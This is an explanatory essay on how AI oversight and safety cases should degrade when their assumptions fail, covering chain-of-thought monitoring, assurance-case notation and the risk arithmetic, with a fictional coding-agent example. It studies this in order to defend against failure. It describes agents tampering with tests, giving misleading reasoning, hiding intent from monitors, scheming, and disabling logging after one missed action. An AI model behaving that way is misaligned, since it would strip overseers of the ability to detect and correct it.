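# Graceful degradation of assurance: what AI oversight should do when its safety assumptions fail

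## Safety guarantees, monitors and the assumptions beneath them

AI agents are programs, built around language models, that carry out tasks with some independence, such as writing and running code, editing files, sending messages and changing settings on other systems. A company that deploys an agent usually watches it with a monitor, which is a person, a program or a second model that can raise an alarm or block an action. Assurance, a term from safety engineering, means confidence, justified by argument and evidence, that such an arrangement is acceptably safe in a stated setting. It always rests on assumptions, which are conditions the argument depends on but does not establish, and sooner or later some of them fail. Graceful degradation of assurance means that the safety claim then weakens by a known and limited amount, with a response already planned, rather than collapsing without anyone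 noticing.

### What a monitor does

Many current agents write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they act. This visible reasoning, also called a chain of thought, often contains signs, missing from a log of actions, of what the agent is trying to do. For example, an agent told to make a program pass its tests can repair the program or alter the tests so that they pass regardless. Both appear in the log as edits to files, but the agent may have written in its reasoning that the repair looks hard and the tests would be easier to change.

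In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), a language model read other models' reasoning and detected this kind of test-tampering, as well as attempts to deceive users. OpenAI's later *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) described such monitoring as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, reports that it outperformed action-only monitoring in practical settings, but warns that it may be fragile under different training procedures, different data or further scaling. OpenAI lists it as one layer of safeguards among several, alongside safety training, behavioural testing and automated code review.

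### A running example

This example and its numbers are fictional. A software company runs a coding agent that takes one million actions a month, of which 100 are harmful, such as deleting a customer's records or adding an insecure change to a product. A monitor reads the agent's visible reasoning and actions. It catches 95 of the 100 harmful actions when its assumptions hold and 40 when they fail. The company also has a simpler detector that reads only the actions and catches 70 whether or not those assumptions hold.

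| Detector | Assumptions | Harmful actions caught | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and actions | hold | 95 | 5 |
| Reasoning and actions | fail | 40 | 60 |
| Actions alone | either way | 70 | 30 |

A miss is a harmful event that the monitor lets pass, and a false alarm is a harmless event that it flags. The company's main monitor flags only 0.5% of harmless actions, but that amounts to about 5,000 false alarms a month. It raises 95 true alarms in the same period, so fewer than one alarm in fifty is real.

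### Why the guarantee begins with "if"

The company can defend the claim that, if certain conditions hold, the expected number of harmful actions that get past its safeguards is at most five a month. This is weaker than what it would like to tell its customers, which is that at most five get past each month. The claim it can defend depends mainly on four conditions.

1. **The visible reasoning reflects what drives the actions.** Otherwise the monitor is reading a cover story, or text with no bearing on what the agent does.
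2. **The monitor is running and sees complete logs.** It cannot flag an action that never reached it.
3. **The tasks resemble those the company tested the monitor on.** The figure of 95 comes from some set of test cases, and nothing guarantees it for work of a different kind.
4. **People answer alarms before harm is done.** An alarm stops nothing by itself, and in this company somebody has to look at about 170 of them a day.

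The second and fourth assumptions also matter. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots, lists incomplete coverage, stale information, service interruption and alert overload among the ways monitors themselves fail. The example is too optimistic in giving all four failures the same figure of 40, because a monitor that has stopped running catches nothing. The action-only detector also needs logs and attentive staff, and the first assumption is the only one it can do without entirely.

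More work could perhaps remove some of the assumptions behind the guarantee. The company can test whether the agent's reasoning is informative, but then it must assume that the agent behaves in the test as it does in service. Even a mathematical proof depends on assumptions. Gopinath (2026) writes in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* that a formal certificate establishes only the properties that its specification expresses, under its stated assumptions. Gopinath had met the problem decades earlier at Bell Labs, in telephone switches whose clocks drifted apart and so dropped or repeated data. A proof showed that, under the hypotheses of a mathematical model, feedback would bring the clocks into step or keep the error bounded. Whether that result applied to an operating network depended on its delays, its layout and the accuracy of its equipment, so a network could still lose data even if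 the proof was correct.

Gopinath also separates a universal guarantee from a probabilistic one, which needs a stated probability model and a risk threshold. The coding company's claim is probabilistic, so the quality of its measurements matters as well. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) reports a real case of both difficulties. Yang and Wang attached a monitor to the pedestrian-detection system of a simulated car. The monitor's rule required that any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres keep a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of video frames. Across 100 difficult scenarios, with rain, fog, glare and partly hidden pedestrians, the detection system broke the rule's underlying safety requirement in 31 without giving any error signal. The monitor caught 29 of these. In the other two, the system had confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such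 as a statue, and the rule did not cover mislabelling. Yang and Wang call this a specification gap and not a monitor failure. That is fair as engineering, since the monitor worked as designed, but the pedestrian was still at risk because the designers had wrongly assumed that the rule covered the dangerous cases.

The same experiment included 100 ordinary scenarios, in which the monitor raised no false alarms. Yang and Wang calculate that this result shows, with 95% confidence, only that the true false-alarm rate is at most 3.6%. By the same calculation, a company would need more than 700 runs without a false alarm to claim a rate of at most 0.5%. Those runs would also have to resemble the company's real work, which is the third assumption again.

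*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) sets two requirements for an assumption about a system. It should be sufficient, meaning that the modelled system passes its safety check when constrained by the assumption, and it should be safety-relevant, meaning that its failure is associated with failures of safety. The paper measures safety relevance with a number between 0 and 1, where lower is tighter. If the model has the value e₁ and the assumption e₂, the chance that the system is safe after the assumption has failed is at most e₁ + e₂. With values of 0.1 and 0.2, that chance is at most 30%. This limit makes a warning about a broken assumption worth acting on. The assumptions behind AI monitoring are seldom so closely tied to safety, and one of them can fail, or come into serious doubt, without visible harm for a long time.

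### Lost performance and lost assurance

Suppose an update increases the harmful actions the company's agent takes from 100 to 300 a month. The monitor still catches 95% of them but misses 15, so the *system* performs worse. Now suppose instead that the agent still takes 100 harmful actions a month, but its reasoning no longer reflects what drives it. The *monitor* performs worse because it catches 40 of those actions and misses 60.

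In a third scenario, the agent takes 100 harmful actions and the monitor catches 95, so five get past, as they did last month. But the company has learned of a mistake in the agent's training that could have made its reasoning misleading. Until it finds out more, it can no longer defend the figure of five, only a range of five to 60. The company has lost assurance, meaning its grounds for believing that the arrangement works, even though performance hasn't changed.

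People tend to confuse the last two because both sound like doubts about whether the monitor is working, and the dashboard often can't settle those doubts. When the monitor's true alarms drop from 95 to 40, total alarms drop only from about 5,095 to about 5,040, while chance alone typically moves the number of false alarms by about 70 from month to month. Staff who investigate every alarm will find fewer real ones, but they would also find fewer if the agent had become better behaved.

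An assumption violation occurs when an assumption is false, whether or not anyone has noticed. This is separate from whether there are grounds for believing the assumption. A company may keep trusting an assumption that failed months ago, or may lose its reasons for trusting one that is still true.

OpenAI went through something close to the whole sequence. Its models learn partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts and training strengthens whatever scored well. If the grader can see the reasoning, training may favour reasoning that looks good over reasoning that is informative. OpenAI had shown in 2025 that penalising "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehaviour in place and taught models to hide their intent, and it had a policy against grading reasoning directly. A new automated check then found that this policy had been breached. OpenAI's *Investigating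 the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that graders had scored the chain of thought in some training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and two mini models, all of which had already been released. The company found no clear reduction in how well these models could be monitored, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with that analysis.

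The discovery did not change the models or, as far as anyone could measure, the monitoring, but it removed one of the two reasons for trusting that monitoring. Until then, OpenAI could point both to a training process that left the reasoning alone and to good test results. For these models, only the test results remained. The first reason had in fact been invalid since the faulty runs, so confidence in the models' reasoning had been higher than the facts warranted until the discovery corrected it.

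*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post by Redwood Research, criticises a similar accident at Anthropic. The accident affected around 8% of the training episodes of the model Claude Mythos Preview and was at least the second independent incident of its kind. The post says it significantly reduced confidence that the model's reasoning would reveal an intent to misbehave. Confidence can fall in this way without anyone having caught the model concealing something. The post adds that Anthropic's own risk report did not rely much on the reasoning being readable, so the accident weakened the company's stated safety claims less than it might have. How much a mistake weakens a safety claim depends on how much of the argument rested on the point in question. An assurance case, the structured argument and evidence offered for a safety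 claim, can be used to trace this.

A loss of assurance that changed no outcome last month still matters, because the company sets next month's permissions and staffing based on how many misses it believes there were. A company that believes there were five will give its agent more freedom than one that thinks there might have been 60.

### Where the phrase comes from

Computer engineers had the idea of graceful degradation before the term existed. Anderson, Hoffman and colleagues (1962), in *D825*, describe a Burroughs machine for military command and control. They rejected a single computer because the failure of any part would disable all of it, and chose interchangeable modules instead. When one module failed, the rest carried on, "perhaps at a reduced rate".

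The phrase "graceful degradation" was in use by October 1966. In NASA's *Spaceborne Multiprocessing Seminar* (1966), three Autonetics engineers, Williman, Koczela and Burnett, discussed computers for a crewed Mars mission of 420 days. With a modular design, they wrote, a failure might remove only part of the computing capacity, "thereby giving the possibility of 'graceful degradation.'" They put the term in quotation marks, perhaps because it was new or borrowed. Their plan already depended on detecting failures. In critical phases such as entry into Mars orbit, the system had about five seconds to detect a failure, isolate it and switch to a backup, and their reliability simulations assumed a 0.99 probability of detection. The term later became part of the computing vocabulary, and the dictionary entry *fail-soft* uses it for the state of a system that provides a reduced level of service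 despite a single fault.

Machine learning adopted the phrase with a slightly different meaning. In *Graceful Degradation and Related Fields*, Dymond (2021) uses it to mean limiting the drop in a model's performance as its data move further from what it was trained on. Dymond remarks that the errors themselves are less of a problem than how they occur, since models are often confidently wrong on unfamiliar data. This is close to the question of assurance, but it still concerns degraded performance. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) is closer because it degrades the specification itself. GR(1) is a type of formal specification that pairs assumptions about a system's surroundings with guarantees about its behaviour. The method weakens the assumptions, and where necessary the guarantees, to preserve as much as possible of the original requirements.

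The coding company's assurance degrades gracefully if the company learns that the agent's reasoning has become unreliable, switches to the action-only detector and changes its claim from five misses a month to 30. It does not degrade gracefully if the company keeps reporting five while 60 get past.

### Three responses

Switching detectors is one of three broad options. Yang and Wang describe similar options for cars, but theirs respond to misbehaviour by the AI component rather than to doubt about an assumption.

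A *fallback detector* is a simpler monitor that takes over, or carries more weight, when the main one is no longer trustworthy. The company accepts 30 misses to rule out 60. The counterpart in Yang and Wang's scheme is a switch to a redundant component, preferably a simple controller without AI.

Under a *conservative posture*, the agent keeps working but with fewer permissions or more checks. For example, it might need a person's approval before accessing live customer data. Similarly, a car with impaired vision can slow down and keep more distance from the vehicle ahead.

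A *halt* stops the agent's activity until a stated condition is met. For the car, this is a controlled emergency stop. A halt helps only if the system has a safe state, meaning one it can reach and remain in without causing unacceptable harm. An agent halfway through moving a database may not have one.

A halt also eliminates harmful actions more reliably than any detector, but only by stopping the other 999,900 actions as well. Gopinath makes the general point that if a specification only limits what a system may do, the system can satisfy it by refusing every useful task. Gopinath therefore wants the specification to include what the system must still be able to do.

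## How an assurance case records its assumptions and loses support

An assurance case links each safety claim to whatever supports it, so when an assumption fails, a company can work out which claims it must give up and which it can keep. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of such cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The car industry and healthcare have since adopted them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed them for the most capable general-purpose AI models, as a tool for both company self-regulation and government regulation.

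### The parts of a case

A *claim* is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the monitor catches 95 of every 100 harmful actions". An *argument step* is the reason for thinking that a claim follows from other claims or from evidence. *Evidence* includes test results, audits and operating records. *Context* specifies what a claim is about, such as the version of the agent and the kind of work. A case also lists the *assumptions* it depends on.

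A *defeater* is a reason to doubt a claim, its evidence, or the inference from the evidence to the claim. Reports of dozens of unflagged deletions would cast doubt on the claim of 95, and mislabelled test cases would cast doubt on the evidence. If the agent could recognise a test and reasoned more frankly there than in service, the test results would be accurate but would no longer support the claim.

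Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), one of two common notations for assurance cases, is a kind of diagram that originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) maintains its standard. Claims go in rectangles, argument steps in parallelograms and references to evidence in circles. Arrows with solid heads lead from a claim to its support, and arrows with hollow heads lead to context and assumptions. Assumptions go in ovals marked "A", and the standard defines an assumption as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement".

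The safety consultancy Adelard developed the other notation, which it describes in *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*. Authors build a case from those three elements and can write an assumption as a side-claim attached to the argument step that needs it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) does roughly this in a case for RobotCorp, a fictional robot manufacturer that wants a coding agent to write its product software. Using a side-claim has some practical effect because it prompts readers to look for evidence, whereas a GSN oval marks a place where the authors have deliberately stopped arguing.

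Until recently GSN had no standard way to record objections. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) introduced one, citing Charles Haddon-Cave's criticisms of bias in safety cases. Haddon-Cave is the lawyer who led the inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft in 2006. A dashed arrow now shows a challenge, and a cross shows that a challenge has succeeded. Either can apply to a single element or to the link between two. OpenAI's discovery that it had accidentally graded its models' reasoning would have appeared in such a diagram as a dashed arrow pointing at an assumption, with no cross.

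### A case for the coding agent

The company's main claim is that, in an average month, at most five harmful actions get past its safeguards. The context is the agent's present version, permissions and type of work. The argument step is arithmetic. If the agent attempts 100 harmful actions, the main monitor flags 95 and staff stop everything it flags, then five get past the safeguards. The details below are fictional, like the rest of the example.

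| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| The agent attempts about 100 harmful actions a month | Audit of past actions and their effects | Logs are complete |
| The main monitor flags 95 of them | Test with 100 planted harmful actions | Reasoning reflects what drives the actions; monitor is running and sees complete logs; work resembles the test |
| Staff stop every flagged action before it does harm | Records of past alarms | People keep answering alarms in time |
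| The action-only detector flags 70 of them | The same test | Detector is running and sees complete logs; work resembles the test |

The action-only detector supports a reserve claim that at most 30 harmful actions a month would get past it if the company relied on it alone. The main claim does not depend on this detector.

Suppose the company has to drop the assumption that the reasoning reflects what drives the actions. The claim that the main monitor flags 95 of them then loses its support. The monitor did flag 95 planted actions in the test, but the company no longer has grounds to expect the same in service. In GSN, the cross would go on the arrow between the test and the claim. The main claim also loses its support, because its arithmetic uses the 95, though both claims may still be true.

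The claims about the audit and the action-only detector still hold, because neither used the reasoning. The claim about staff becomes weaker. Past records show that staff stopped what the monitor flagged, but they may have relied on the agent's explanation to decide which alarms were real. If so, a plausible cover story could persuade them to dismiss a true alarm. The reserve claim depends on the same staff, so it is weaker too. Before the company can defend the figure of 30, it needs staff to judge alarms from the actions alone, and it needs some evidence that they can.

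Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, give rules for tracing the effects of a change through a GSN diagram. A challenge to an assumption spreads to the claim that relies on it, to everything beneath that claim, and upwards to whatever the claim supports. The rules are deliberately pessimistic, marking everything the change might affect, and an engineer then decides which marks matter. Kelly and McDermid suggest that engineers record their reasons each time they decide there is no impact, because a mistake there can hide the full consequences of a change.

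These rules would not have found the problem with the staff, because nobody had recorded that the staff relied on the reasoning. Kelly and McDermid acknowledge that many cases leave assumptions implicit. In their example, the safety argument for a warning buzzer in British trains assumes that drivers will act on it. If the buzzer sounds more often than necessary, drivers may learn to cancel it by reflex, and the assumption would then be false even though the written argument had not changed.

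Problems with evidence affect the claims above it, but Kelly and McDermid repair the argument from the top down, starting with the highest claim affected. They consider whether to weaken the requirement, restrict the context or find new evidence. The coding company could claim 30 misses instead of five, confine the agent to work where a miss does little harm, or run a new test of whether the reasoning is informative. It would then need to trace the effects of each repair, since moving the agent to different work, for example, could break the assumption that its tasks resemble those in the test.

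### Designs that prepare for the loss

Kelly and McDermid recommend building an assurance case from the start with separate lines of argument, each sufficient alone, and with safety margins, where the evidence supports more than the claim requires. Their main example has both. The shutdown system of a nuclear reactor must respond within five seconds. One line of argument uses static analysis, which calculates the slowest path through the software without running it, and the other uses tests. Engineers then discover a flaw in the analysis tool. The test results still support the claim, with time to spare, so the engineers can accept a weaker argument for a while or repeat the analysis with a corrected tool.

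The coding company has this protection only if it can tolerate 30 misses a month. Either detector would then be enough to support its claim, and the main monitor would leave a margin of 25 misses. If the company has promised its customers no more than five misses a month, the action-only detector alone cannot support that promise.

Separate lines of argument also need to be independent. The company tested both detectors on the same planted actions, so if those were unrealistic, both figures are wrong. This would be a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several safeguards at once. Kelly and McDermid warn that a GSN diagram does not show every dependency between pieces of evidence, so it might not show this one. Barrett and colleagues identify a subtler version at RobotCorp, which plans to check the agent's code with several tools. If the agent helped write those tools, they could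 all miss the same flaws, so using several would be no better than using one.

A *conditional safety certificate* sets out the weaker claims in advance. *WAP* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2021) describes such certificates for machines whose makers cannot foresee every combination. For example, a baler can control the speed and steering of the tractor that pulls it, and there are too many pairings of models to analyse each one beforehand. Experts therefore check a safety argument that contains several possible guarantees, each with its own conditions. Some conditions are demands on the other machine. Others are runtime evidence, which means any yes-or-no check during operation, such as whether the temperature is within a safe range. The machines evaluate the conditions themselves to work out which guarantees currently apply.

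The coding company could write a certificate with two guarantees. It would guarantee at most five misses while all four assumptions held, and at most 30 if only the assumption about reasoning had failed and staff were judging alarms from actions alone. In every other case there would be no guarantee, and the agent would have to stop or work under much tighter limits. Nobody would have to improvise a new safety argument on the day of the failure. But a certificate can only use arguments that still hold after a failure, so the company could not offer the second guarantee without its second detector.

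It is also limited because its checks must return yes or no. That works for a machine's temperature, which a thermometer can measure, but there is only indirect evidence of whether an agent's reasoning reflects what drives its actions. If the check is unreliable, the certificate will continue to show the stronger guarantee after the basis for it has disappeared. Schneider and colleagues describe their certificates as an "embryonic" version of a living assurance case, which accompanies each component throughout its life.

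*Dynamic safety cases* come closer to that idea. A conditional certificate switches between guarantees that people wrote earlier, whereas a dynamic case lets them revise the argument as experience accumulates. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposed this with an example from aviation. The four-page paper presents principles and a lifecycle and identifies what a formal version would need, so it is more a research programme than a tested method.

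*Dynamic Assurance Cases*, a later set of slides by Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023), describes the traditional view that the proposal challenged. Traditional cases aim to establish enough confidence at design time to approve a system for service. On that view, engineers should not update the argument often, and needing to update it after the system enters operation implies that it was invalid from the start. This discourages companies from repairing a case, because doing so amounts to admitting that the original approval was a mistake. The slides instead describe work on updating the case and on safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken in service.

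Frontier AI makes revision harder to avoid, since a supplier may replace the model behind an agent within weeks. RobotCorp's case therefore ties its main claim to a particular model version, set of permissions and scaffold (the software that connects the model to its tools). The claim covers three months, but a change to the version, permissions or scaffold triggers a new evaluation. Until the agent passes, it can propose code changes but cannot merge them into the product. This combines a dynamic case with something like a conditional certificate. A change of version is easy to detect, but an assumption that fails while the version stays the same would not trigger a new evaluation.

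Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's *Assurance 2.0*, the method Barrett and colleagues draw on, puts more emphasis on doubt. It aims for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no remaining doubt is serious enough to overturn the decision. To get there, a team writes a positive account of why the claim holds, searches for defeaters in a negative account, and assesses the remaining risk and doubt.

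Barrett and colleagues list the defeaters for RobotCorp in a table, with the part of the case each one attacks, its status and its severity. Some have an obvious remedy, such as defining a vague term, but others do not. For example, continued use of the agent may change how employees behave in ways nobody can foresee. Barrett and colleagues rate this as a high-severity doubt that more evidence or better arguments cannot resolve. The person who approves the agent must either accept such a doubt or decline to proceed. It is unclear from this example how well Assurance 2.0 helps with that choice, because they judged the RobotCorp case too immature to produce the assessment of residual risk and confidence.

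They also use the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term *felicitous falsehood* for a simplifying assumption that is strictly false but true enough for the decision at hand. The coding company's assumption is probably a felicitous falsehood at best, since nobody expects an agent's reasoning to be a complete record of what drives it. The company needs to know whether the record is good enough to support a catch rate of 95. Barrett and colleagues examined four candidates for felicitous falsehoods in the material RobotCorp had inherited, and none qualified. Three became defeaters, and a change to the case had already made the fourth obsolete.

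### An assumption that nothing could refute

RobotCorp had taken part of its case from one that Google DeepMind published in 2025. DeepMind argued that a model would need both great stealth and a basic awareness of its situation to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that the people in charge do not share. It concluded that the model in question did not have both. DeepMind reasoned partly by analogy that because employees under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause unacceptable harm without exceptional stealth, an AI agent under similar oversight cannot either. This assumes that oversight works as well on an AI agent as on a person.

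Barrett and colleagues withdrew that assumption even though they could not show that it was false. The assumption did not specify a number for how well oversight had to work, so no measurement could count against it. They write, "An argument that cannot fail isn't helping the case." They left the assumption in the document, marked as withdrawn, so that later readers could follow the change.

The coding company's own assumption might not meet this demanding standard, because "the visible reasoning reflects what drives the actions" does not specify how often or how closely. The company could instead assume that, for at least 95 of every 100 harmful actions in service, the reasoning and actions together contain enough signs for the monitor to flag them. This may be hard to check, but the company would know what result would prove it wrong.

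RobotCorp's replacement has that form. Its checks must prevent or detect at least a proportion *E* of the harmful changes that a specified adversary would attempt, with few enough false alarms for the developers to keep working. The adversary writes code at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer, knows the whole review process and can spread an attack across any number of changes. It cannot alter the system that runs the checks or the record that traces each change to an approved request.

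To support the new claim, RobotCorp has to show that every change goes through the checks, that the checking tools do not share blind spots, that a person or tool examines the agent's changes both individually and together, and that the company can suspend the agent and withdraw its code when it detects scheming. These properties must also not fail for the same reason, but none of this requires a human reviewer to outwit the agent.

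The replacement also changed the list of doubts. Of the ten defeaters that had applied to the oversight argument, Barrett and colleagues treat four as cancelled: that the agent may write code better than any reviewer, produce more than reviewers can read, split an attack across several changes, and influence reviewers through its descriptions of its own work. All four were reasons to doubt that human reviewers can beat the agent, and the case no longer includes that claim.

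"Cancelled" overstates what happened to at least the last two doubts. The same case records that the agent's descriptions can still steer a reviewer's attention, even though reviewers do not see its explanation at first. It also records that there is no established practice for detecting attacks split across several changes, so RobotCorp would have to set its targets from scratch. The doubts now apply to the new claims instead of the old assumption, which is still useful because each one now has a test that could settle it. For split attacks, the plan is to plant some that span two to five changes and measure how many the checks find.

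Nobody has run those tests. *E* has no value yet, and the case describes its evidence on code oversight as still to be gathered. Barrett and colleagues therefore replaced a claim that could not fail with an untested one that can, and they changed the decision to match. RobotCorp's managers were originally deciding whether to deploy the agent. In the revised scenario, they decide only whether to fund the controls and evidence that a later deployment decision would need. When a case loses support, scaling down the decision is sometimes better than repairing the argument.

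### The dispute over AI safety cases

Some safety engineers doubt that safety cases for frontier AI can do this job in their present form. One of them is Ibrahim Habli, who helped propose dynamic safety cases in 2015. Feakins and colleagues argue that the AI alignment field, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, uses the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the method. Buhl and others recommend safety cases partly because of their track record in aviation, nuclear power and similar industries. That record supports using them for AI only if developers also adopt the techniques that produced it.

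Feakins and colleagues' main complaint is that many of the alignment field's safety case sketches start too late. They argue that these sketches mainly justify releasing a finished model because tests have not found it doing anything dangerous. In established industries, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of use. An aircraft engine, for example, is safe to use because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and tests are only part of the argument. Feakins and colleagues also find errors in how the sketches are constructed. In one, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument to explain why the evidence is enough.

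This criticism is persuasive for visible reasoning. OpenAI's accidental grading weakened its argument from training but not its test results. A case that began with the tests on the finished model would have had no claim about training for the discovery to undermine. Omitting the argument step causes a similar problem. If evidence sits directly under a claim, the case has nowhere to record the assumption that connects them, so there is nothing to cross out when it fails.

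The engineers' alternative is also far from complete. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "balanced, integrated and grounded" argument that covers the whole system and not just the model. Feakins and colleagues give a GSN example that covers development, deployment and monitoring after deployment. Part of its argument about deceptive models relies on training that makes their reasoning more faithful and on monitoring that detects unfaithful reasoning. The evidence for both consists of placeholders, such as an "X%" increase in faithfulness, and the missing results are the hardest part to supply.

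*Will Safety Cases have a strong, positive influence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that writing a safety case forces researchers to make their reasoning explicit and to confront assumptions and rare failures that standard evaluations might miss. The RobotCorp safety case provides some support for this. It limits the total probability of harm from scheming to below 1 in 40,000, to be divided between harm through product code and harm through the agent's direct actions on company systems, but the claim for product code alone uses the entire 1 in 40,000. Barrett and colleagues note that they have not yet set the shares. Because the case's structure is explicit, an outsider can see that the shares do not add up, which would be impossible in a prose report that only called the risk low.

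The same essay warns that people whose task is to build an argument for safety have an incentive to find one, which may produce false assurance at considerable expense. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has made a similar objection. Feakins and colleagues report that he thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead, and they reply that a proper safety case *is* a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. Safety engineers already have a name for the failure Greenblatt describes, "paper safety", so decades of experience have evidently not eliminated it.

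The defence therefore applies only to cases in which somebody is looking for flaws. Writing down a case exposes the assumptions its authors think of, and a sceptical reviewer may find others, such as the coding company's reliance on staff who read the agent's explanations. AI could make such review less reliable. Barrett and colleagues warn that AI-generated documents can look coherent even when no person understands their argument. RobotCorp's case therefore bars the coding agent from working on the safety case, the review process or the decision to deploy. The ban is currently a policy with no technical enforcement, and the authors list as a defeater that a breach might go unnoticed.

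## How much of a guarantee survives a failed assumption

An assurance case shows which claims lose support when an assumption fails, but not how much safety remains. After a failure, the coding company might have to raise its claim of five misses a month to six, or to 30, or drop the claim without a replacement.

### What makes a degradation graceful

A system degrades gracefully if a small violation of its safety assumptions can cause only a small loss of safety. More exactly, let *v* measure how badly an assumption fails, and let *L* be the resulting loss of safety. Degradation is graceful if L ≤ f(v), where f is a function that the designers worked out beforehand, with f(0) = 0 and f(v) approaching zero as *v* does. A large violation may still cause a large loss.

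Suppose the coding agent's reasoning is misleading for two of its 100 harmful actions in a month. The monitor misses 5% of the other 98, or 4.9 on average. Even if it misses both of the misleading ones, the total averages 6.9, because each misleading explanation adds at most one miss. But this limit holds only if one miss cannot cause others. If the agent has permission to change the logging system, a single missed action could stop the monitor from detecting anything the agent does afterward. Whether the company's safety degrades gracefully therefore depends on the agent's permissions as well as the monitor.

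Many guarantees have no such limit. Zhou, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2007), in *Graceful Degradation Via Versions*, describe the problem in storage systems that keep several copies of each file. These systems work correctly up to a certain number of failures, then either stop or behave incorrectly. They write that graceful degradation "removes the cliff". Because any system that has not shut down completely could claim to degrade gracefully, they require a system to do something meaningful in its degraded state.

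A guarantee can disappear all at once when an assumption fails, partly because of the way engineers write specifications. A typical specification has the form "if the assumptions hold, then the guarantees hold", which is true whenever the assumptions are false, no matter what the system does. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, give the example of a flight control system that must work as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. When one plane too many arrives, the system could stop serving all of them and still meet its specification. Ignoring the extra plane or responding a little more slowly would be better, but the specification doesn't require the system to do either.

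It also gives no reason to keep the assumption true. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a football coach who promises to win if no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning or by injuring a player. Similarly, if the coding company promises only that misses will stay at five as long as the agent's reasoning is informative, it can keep that promise by training the agent in a way that makes the reasoning uninformative.

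### Averaging over success and failure

To make an unconditional claim, the company has to combine what happens when the assumption holds with what happens when it fails. If A stands for "the assumption holds" and the vertical bar means "given that", the law of total probability gives:

P(harm) = P(harm | A) × P(A) + P(harm | not A) × P(not A)

The same weighting gives the expected number of misses. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent's reasoning is uninformative for a whole month. The company then expects 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 60 = 10.5 misses, compared with five if the assumption were certain to hold. Six of the 10.5 come from months when the assumption fails, so even a monitor that caught everything while it held would miss six a month on average, which is still more than five.

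It can do better by responding to failures. Suppose it detects 80% of violations immediately and raises no false alarms. If it switches to the action-only detector each time, the expected number of misses is 4.5 + 0.1 × (0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 60) = 8.1. If it halts the agent instead, the detected violations cause no misses and the total falls to 5.7, although this leaves out the downsides of halting. The table repeats the calculation for other probabilities of failure.

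| Chance that the assumption fails | No response | Switch detectors | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.6 | 5.3 | 5.1 |
| 10% | 10.5 | 8.1 | 5.7 |
| 30% | 21.5 | 14.3 | 7.1 |

Very different risks can have the same average. A 10% chance might mean that the assumption fails in about one month out of ten, or that there is a one-in-ten chance it has been false all along. Without a response, the company expects 126 misses a year in both cases. In the second case, however, the true expected number is either 60 or 720, and the company doesn't know which. A newly discovered mistake in the agent's training would create this second kind of doubt.

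### When the argument itself may be wrong

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies the same formula to global catastrophes, with A meaning that the argument in a safety report is sound. Suppose a report gives the chance of a catastrophe as one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe if it is, the overall chance is just over one in a million. This is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

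The chance that the report is flawed is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also discuss a safety analysis for a particle accelerator at Brookhaven that put the annual risk of creating a hypothetical form of matter that could consume the Earth below two in a billion. The analysis had about 30 steps, so an error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake.

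Five years after the accelerator started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in its safety analysis. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but nobody would have been around to observe the Earth's destruction. Their corrected estimate of the risk was under one in a trillion per year, lower than the original. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, so P(harm | not A), the probability of harm when the assumption fails, need not be near 1.

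This correction matters most when the original estimate is tiny. Ord and colleagues note that it might change a 10% risk only to 10.001%. The coding company's 5% miss rate is not tiny, but the correction still doubles it, because the chance of failure is high, at 10%, and a failure multiplies the misses by twelve.

Bev Littlewood and other researchers at City University in London encountered a similar problem while studying software reliability. In *Confidence*, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) describe a dependability case as reasoning that supports a claim at a particular level of confidence. An engineer might be 99% confident, for example, that a reactor's protection system fails on fewer than one in 10,000 of the occasions that call for it. That leaves a 1% chance that the claim is false, with no limit on how often the system might fail in that case.

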